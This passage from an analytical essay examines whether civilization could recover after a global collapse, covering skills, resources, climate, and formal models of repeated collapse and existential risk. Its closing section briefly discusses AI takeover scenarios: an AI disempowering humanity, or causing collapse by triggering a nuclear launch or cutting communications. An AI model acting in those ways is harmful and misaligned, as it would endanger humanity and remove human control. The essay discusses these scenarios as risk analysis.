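These estimates differ largely because of different readings of the Industrial Revolution. Several societies developed farming independently, but only one developed industry. The philosopher Karim Jebari argues that this gives good reason to expect farming to return after a collapse, but little reason to expect industry to return. China and Bengal had most of the conditions usually associated with industrialization, such as capital-intensive manufacturing, but still didn't industrialize.

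Song dynasty China is an especially difficult case for those who are optimistic about recovery. Between 960 and 1127 its people had blast furnaces, movable-type printing and water-powered textile machinery, and their iron output soared. Growth stalled in the thirteenth century as the dynasty fell. Some historians think that China, or Rome before it, could have gone on to industrialize fully with better luck. Others think Britain had a rare combination of high wages, cheap energy, a scientific culture and institutions that rewarded inventors. Baum and colleagues reason that if industry needs many such conditions, survivors are unlikely to have them all at once.

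MichaelA replies to Jebari that farming spread slowly enough for other societies to invent it on their own, even if they were thousands of years behind, whereas industry reached the rest of the world within decades, before anyone else had time to invent it. We would therefore expect a single origin whether industrialization was easy or hard. This greatly weakens Jebari's argument, but it provides no positive evidence that industry would return.

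David Manheim, responding to MichaelA, thinks earlier societies mainly lacked the awareness that progress in a given area was possible. People living among the ruins of cities would know that their ancestors had flying machines. This awareness seems the best reason to expect a second industrial revolution to come more easily than the first, and it would survive even a severe loss of practical skill.

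Rodriguez doubts that survivors could reject technology for long, even if they blamed it for the collapse. Every group would have to keep rejecting it for centuries, although any group that took it up again would gain an immediate advantage.

### Would survivors know enough?

People can know that something is possible without knowing how to do it. People on the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. After the fall of Rome, builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures and didn't regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing.

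The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains how small populations can lose skills. Most learners end up slightly worse than their teacher. In a large population, a few become better and others copy them. In a small one, nobody may surpass the teacher, so the skill declines with each generation. Scattered groups of survivors would be vulnerable to this even if each began with competent farmers and smiths.

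Unlike the Torres Islanders, survivors of a modern collapse would have books. Rodriguez writes that the world has about 2.6 million libraries, some 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. She quotes a story from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in which Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian after the Second World War about burying microfilm copies of the printed record. The librarian drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped the idea, partly because libraries in university towns would probably survive anyway.

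Books preserve ideas like germ theory and crop rotation better than the hands-on skills of a trade, but surviving objects would help make up for lost skills. It took two or three centuries of gradual improvement to make the first precise metal screws, but someone who salvages a good lead screw can use it to cut many more. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop starting with clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, though he had modern knowledge and a modern society to feed him.

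Rapid population growth would also limit the loss of skills. At the peak growth rate of the 1960s, about 2.2 percent a year, a population grows tenfold in roughly a century. In her interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez says that an agricultural society might take about 240 years to do the same. That requires growth of nearly 1 percent a year, slightly faster than the number of registered households grew in Song China during its boom. Europe needed two centuries to make up its losses from the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of its people. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take between 660 and 1,600 years, which is a long time for small communities to preserve a difficult craft.

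Blanco and colleagues note that preparation can increase how much survives a collapse and help recovery begin sooner. They suggest "recovery kits" of essential knowledge and point to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which holds more than a million seed samples.

### Could the climate prevent it?

Seeds are useful only where crops will grow. People have had roughly modern mental abilities for 250,000 to 300,000 years but began farming only in the present warm period, which started a little over 10,000 years ago and has been unusually stable. Baum and colleagues count three warm periods since people gained those abilities and suggest, from this very small sample, that perhaps one in three is suitable for inventing agriculture.

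Past greenhouse gas emissions could delay the next glacial period by 30,000 to 500,000 years, giving survivors more time to rebuild, but the climate would be hotter than the one in which farming began. Rodriguez now worries that extreme warming might make agriculture much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years, and humanity could be unable to recover for millennia.

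This is a strong objection to her expectation that farming would return within years, but it applies mainly to collapses where people lose farming altogether. About two billion people now live by subsistence farming, and a catastrophe would be unlikely to affect every region equally. Traditional crop varieties are also far more productive than the wild plants early farmers started with. Baum and colleagues therefore expect farming to return either soon after the catastrophe, while people still have the seeds and remember how to use them, or much later, when the climate has cooled to something like early Holocene conditions.

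### Are there enough resources left?

Bostrom's 2002 worry that depleted resources could prevent recovery is still the hardest to dismiss. Britain industrialized on coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned the cheapest and most accessible fossil fuels. Dartnell (2015) concluded in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* that industrializing again without them would be difficult.

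Some easily accessible coal remains, however. Rodriguez gives the example of the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850. It is a surface mine, so survivors could reach the coal without especially advanced technology. They couldn't dig it nearly that fast, but they wouldn't need to. A civilization that collapsed a century or two from now, though, might leave much less of it.

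Without coal, survivors could use charcoal, water and wind. Charcoal is renewable and burns hotter than coal, but making it takes a lot of wood. Researchers fitted a traditional windmill with a generator and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That is a little more energy than it takes to support the average European's way of life, and just over half of what it takes for an American's. Survivors could run workshops and lights on such mills long before they could support a modern economy. Making steel, brick and cement also requires intense heat, which is easier to get from a fire than from a windmill.

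Metals are less of a problem, because using them doesn't destroy them. People have depleted the richest ores, but the metal is now in cities and landfills, much of it already refined. Baum and colleagues caution that survivors might not be able to work all of it, since even medieval European forges couldn't melt iron. They also expect the accessible deposits of phosphorus, an essential fertilizer, to be largely depleted, while Rodriguez thinks there is enough to avoid any serious limit on farming for several centuries.

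Recovering once is also easier than recovering repeatedly. Rodriguez thinks the remaining resources might support one or even a few new industrial civilizations, but she is much less sure they could support many, at least with technology similar to today's. Baum and colleagues expect, with low confidence, that each successive civilization would be smaller than the last because it would start with less fossil fuel, though accumulated knowledge and scrap metal could have the opposite effect.

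## What does repeated collapse change in assessing existential risk?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because Earth will remain habitable for another billion years and only the second war would rule out any further human history.

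Bostrom quotes this comparison in his 2013 paper and proposes a rule of thumb he calls *maxipok*, which is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If a collapse is existential only when recovery fails, a natural shortcut for applying the rule is to multiply the chance of a collapse by the chance that nobody recovers and ignore the rest. Someone who gives a global collapse a 5 percent chance and recovery a 90 percent chance would then count only half a percentage point of existential risk. Anyone that confident about recovery would put most of their effort into preventing extinction.

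Until recently, longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, focused mostly on human extinction. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift over the last few years toward AI risks that would leave people alive, such as a small group gaining extreme power. The shift doesn't seem to have brought much more attention to recoverable collapse. In a comment on the article, MacAskill reports a survey of 16 people at a summit in February 2026. They ranked nine areas of work, placing AI-enabled concentration of power first and biological risks fifth. Recovery from a collapse was not among the nine.

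A civilization that regains today's technology also regains the means to bring itself down, and has to survive that period again, so it is a mistake to treat recovery as the end of the danger. Following maxipok doesn't require this mistake, because an outcome counts as OK only if it stays that way.

### A simple model

Suppose each advanced era ends in one of three ways: success, meaning lasting safety, with probability *s*; extinction, with probability *x*; or global collapse, with probability *c*. After a collapse, people recover with probability *r* and begin another era with the same odds. Let *V* be the chance of eventual success at the start of an era. Humanity can succeed directly, or it can collapse, recover and have the same chance again:

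*V* = *s* + *crV*, so *V* = *s*/(1 − *cr*).

If *s* = 0.5, *x* = 0.1, *c* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.9, then *V* is 0.5/0.64, or about 0.78. Just after a collapse, the chance is *rV*, or about 0.70. Extinction would lower the chance from 0.78 to zero, while a collapse would lower it by only 0.08, so a collapse is 10 percent as bad as extinction.

That 10 percent equals 1 − *r*, the chance that recovery fails. When every era has the same odds, the shortcut gives the correct relative harm of a collapse, however many more collapses might follow. Repetition affects this comparison only if later eras differ from the present one.

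Now suppose they are harder, with *s* = 0.3, *x* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.6, and that recovery has a 70 percent chance after every collapse. A later era then has a 0.3/(1 − 0.42) = 0.52 chance of leading to success. Today's chance is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.52, or about 0.64, and a collapse would lower it to 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.36. The collapse now costs about 44 percent as much as extinction. Changing one assumption at a time separates the two effects:

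| Later eras | Chance of recovery | Today's chance of eventual success | Cost of a collapse, relative to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same odds as today | 90% | 78% | 10% |
| Harder | 90% | 73% | 20% |
| Same odds as today | 70% | 69% | 30% |
| Harder | 70% | 64% | 44% |

These numbers are invented only to show how the parts fit together. In the second row, the harder eras double the loss from a collapse, even though recovery is as likely as before. If the argument about breakout is right, a cycle will almost certainly end eventually, and *V* is the chance that it ends well.

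### Counting several attempts

A writer who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Arepo has built more detailed models of this kind. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) divides the future into seven states: extinction, preindustrial, industrial, current perils, future perils, multiplanetary and interstellar. The "perils" are periods when people can destroy civilization but don't yet have self-sustaining settlements isolated from one another. The current one began with nuclear weapons in 1945. Users estimate the probability of moving from each state to the others, and the model calculates the chance of eventually reaching the interstellar state, which also represents any other form of lasting security.

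The model tracks that chance because a civilization that has regained nineteenth-century industry, or even today's technology, still has the most dangerous part ahead of it. Arepo separates current from future perils for three reasons. Later civilizations would have to survive their own versions of the Cuban missile crisis to get back to where people are now, and they would have almost no fossil fuels. However, they would be able to learn from at least one cataclysm and the technology of at least one earlier civilization.

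Arepo's *two tools for rethinking existential risk* (2024) turned the models into calculators. The full version has about 65 required parameters and lets prospects change from one civilization to the next. David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, an organization that works on feeding people after global catastrophes, supplied one set of inputs, and the others are Arepo's:

| Calculator and inputs | Chance of success from today | From a preindustrial state | From an industrial state | Cost of falling to a preindustrial state, relative to extinction |
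|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 52% | 23% | 27% | 56% |
| Full, pessimistic | 38% | 22% | 25% | 44% |
| Full, Denkenberger's inputs | 62% | 45% | 57% | 27% |
| Full, optimistic | 70% | 59% | 69% | 17% |

Arepo describes the inputs as "pulled out of one's butt", so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the sources of the losses are more interesting. In the simple calculator, a civilization that has climbed back into a period of perils has only a 28 percent chance of success. Falling to a preindustrial state lowers the chance of success by 29 percentage points, and 24 of those points remain lost even after technology has fully recovered, so an estimate of recovery alone would miss most of the damage. In the optimistic case, falling to an industrial state lowers the chance by only about one point, so nearly all of the loss from a preindustrial collapse comes from the risk of never industrializing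 again. With those inputs, the usual focus on recovery is about right.

Even the lowest figure in the last column would affect priorities. If a collapse is 17 percent as bad as extinction, removing a 6 percent chance of collapse does about as much good as removing a 1 percent chance of extinction.

### Does each civilization leave less for the next?

The main argument for expecting later eras to be harder is that earlier ones use up the most accessible resources. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, compares civilization to people who live on the apples of a very tall tree. They pick the lowest apples first and build longer ladders to reach the rest. If they lose the ladders, their successors have to start again with no apples left on the low branches.

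The essay's formula for getting through the perils is (1 − *a*)ᴺ, where *a* is the annual risk of collapse and *N* is the number of years the period lasts. After each collapse, scarcer resources slow development and multiply *N* by a factor that Arepo calls friction. In one of the essay's middling cases, the annual risk is 0.3 percent and the first civilization needs 120 years, of which 80 have already passed. Recomputing the results, and adding a row with no friction, gives:

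| Civilization | Years of danger ahead | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 40 | 89% |
| Second, no friction | 120 | 70% |
| Second, 1.4 times slower | 170 | 60% |
| Second, 4 times slower | 480 | 24% |
| Second, 16 times slower | 1,920 | 0.3% |

The row without friction shows a loss unrelated to resources. People have already survived 80 dangerous years, and after a collapse their descendants would have to go through the dangerous period from the beginning. Friction sharply lowers the odds of surviving it. If friction were 4, a third civilization would develop 16 times more slowly than the first and would have practically no chance of getting through.

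If civilization repeatedly collapsed and recovered, no single collapse would be existential by Bostrom's definition, but the chance of success would shrink until it became negligible. Arepo concludes that, on this way of thinking, "nothing and everything is an existential risk". The expected-value definition that Greaves discusses suits repeated collapse better.

One commenter objected that the apple tree story is about recovery, while the formula is about repeated exposure to danger. In the story, scarce apples make it hard to rebuild the ladders, but people are fine once they have rebuilt them. Arepo conceded the point about the story. The same commenter doubted that collapse matters nearly as much as extinction, and pointed out that the formula can't settle this because its result depends on the numbers put into it.

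Leftover materials might also give later civilizations a head start. Arepo replies that this windfall can't offset repeated depletion, and that much of the metal would corrode within perhaps 500 years. This reply is more convincing for a long series of civilizations than for the second one, which might still have accessible coal and plenty of scrap.

The formula also assumes that the risk per year stays the same while development slows down. That makes sense for nuclear war, since a society with nuclear weapons runs some risk every year it keeps them, but less sense for dangerous discoveries. If the risk comes with each new technology, as in Bostrom's urn, a civilization that develops four times more slowly also draws balls four times more slowly, so its total risk need not rise. Friction is therefore most damaging if it leaves people stuck for a long time with weapons they already have.

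### What kind of society would rebuild?

The models so far treat every success as equally valuable. But a rebuilt civilization might reach technological maturity with worse values than people have now, and do much less good with it. Present moral attitudes may owe a lot to luck. A society that grew out of war and scarcity might be more authoritarian or crueler, and if it then spread through space, there might be nobody left to correct it.

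Suppose that each era has the same odds and recovery has a 90 percent chance, as in the first example, but that success after a collapse is worth 20 percent less. A collapse then leaves 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the original expected value, so it is 28 percent as bad as extinction instead of 10 percent.

A collapse could also lower later risk. Bostrom points out that trial and error doesn't work for existential risks, because nobody can learn from the failure. A recoverable collapse, however, leaves people who can learn. He also thinks a major catastrophe might increase support for preventing worse ones, though it would be "the worst possible way for our minds to be concentrated". Another commenter on the fruit-picking essay suggested that a society with few nonrenewable resources would have to live more sustainably, and might end up with better values and a lower risk of collapse. The commenter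 also noted that leftover nuclear weapons could raise the risk.

The lesson of a collapse would have to improve humanity's later odds a great deal to offset the risk of never recovering. If today's odds are those in the first example and the chance of recovery is 90 percent, the rebuilt civilization would need a 93 percent chance of eventual success for the collapse to leave humanity's prospects no worse. Lessons from disasters also tend to be specific. Survivors of a nuclear war would know a great deal about the danger of nuclear weapons, but not necessarily about engineered pathogens, and their descendants would have to remember the lesson through what might be centuries of rebuilding.

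### What if the danger never ends?

All these estimates assume there is a safe state to reach. The philosopher David Thorstad examines what happens without one in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. (Here *r* is a risk, not the chance of recovery.) The whole future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

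Suppose every century carries the same risk *r* and has value *v*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later risks, raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which counts this century and the expected future after it. The gain is therefore *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20 percent or 2 percent, because the survivors face the same danger in the next century.

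Preventing extinction can be worth far more if the danger will soon pass. In Thorstad's calculations, if the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterward, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 16 centuries of human existence. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. He compares a person who faces a 20 percent daily chance of dying over one weekend with a person who faces it for a year. The first has good reason to try hard to survive, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

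Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. People who appeal to humanity's growing wisdom don't explain in detail how it would reduce risk enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies buy more safety, treats consumption as the source of risk, while most pessimists worry about technology.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out catastrophes short of extinction, and says that including them wouldn't make reducing existential risk more important. But his challenge also applies to the absolute value of preventing a recoverable collapse. If high risk recurs forever, there is hardly any chance of an astronomically valuable future, so preventing a collapse can't save one. Even if a collapse is a large fraction as bad as extinction, this is then a much weaker reason to prevent it, because extinction itself would destroy less expected value.

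But the challenge doesn't reduce the fraction, and may increase it. If the whole future is worth four centuries, a collapse that destroyed one century's worth of value would be a quarter as bad as extinction, even if recovery were certain and complete. At a risk of 0.1 percent per century, the same collapse would be about a thousandth as bad. Parfit's gap between the two wars depends on a long future, and it narrows when danger persists, because the deaths in the first war are no longer tiny compared with the value of the future that follows.

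Thorstad's arithmetic also shows that a slower second attempt would be much more dangerous. At a 20 percent risk per century, people have a 64 percent chance of surviving a two-century period of danger. If slower progress stretched that period to eight centuries, their chance would fall to 17 percent.

### Could advanced AI end the cycle?

Thorstad sets aside one way out of the dangerous period, advanced AI, as too large a subject for his paper. In 2009 Bostrom suggested that superintelligence might arrive within a few centuries and would pose grave risks, but that a civilization that survived its creation would have much better prospects, guided by superintelligent foresight. In the simple model, superintelligence would raise the chances of both success and extinction and lower the chance of collapse.

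The cycle could end with technology advancing beyond it, and the outcome could still be bad for people. In his comment on Hutchinson's article, MacAskill says he expects that an AI that disempowered humanity would still spread to the stars. That would end the cycle, but if the AI created little of value with its technology, Bostrom would class the result as a flawed realization.

Arepo thinks artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would quickly lead to extinction, lasting security, or business as usual with a powerful new tool that people could also use as a weapon. The cycle of collapse and recovery would continue only in the third case. The calculators don't treat AI separately, which is a serious gap if it arrives before most of the other dangers have had time to cause harm. Arepo accepts that the fruit-picking argument is irrelevant if three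 claims hold: such AI will arrive in not much more than a decade, it will kill everyone if it goes wrong, and it will solve every other problem if it goes right. Anyone who doubts one of these claims still has some reason to worry about collapse.

The chance of a collapse depends heavily on the length of time considered. At an annual risk of 0.3 percent, it is 3 percent over ten years and 26 percent over a century. At 1.6 percent a year, the highest rate in the fruit-picking essay, it is 15 percent over ten years and 80 percent over a century. Bostrom's few centuries would leave time for a collapse and perhaps a recovery. Hutchinson, writing in May 2026, describes AI progress as continuous and medium-fast, quick enough that governments may not have time to adapt. If superintelligence is only years away, even one collapse probably won't happen first, and there is certainly no time for a long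 series.

A collapse before superintelligence is built would delay it, because survivors would have to rebuild the industries that make chips and power data centers. A later society would then decide how to build superintelligence, based on whatever values and knowledge of AI safety that society had.

AI could also bring down civilization without ending the cycle, for instance by triggering a nuclear launch or shutting down communications. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 failure-mode analysis, lists recoverable catastrophe among the possible results, alongside irreversible collapse, extinction and permanent human disempowerment. Even a very long collapse can be recoverable, so a failure to rebuild by some date doesn't prove that people never will.

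The analysis expresses the existential risk from an AI-driven catastrophe as *p*(1 − *Q*), where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *Q* is the probability of then avoiding all three permanent outcomes. Avoiding them requires more than recovery, because a society could regain all its technology after people had permanently lost control over its direction. For repeated collapse, *Q* would also have to account for the dangers of every later era.
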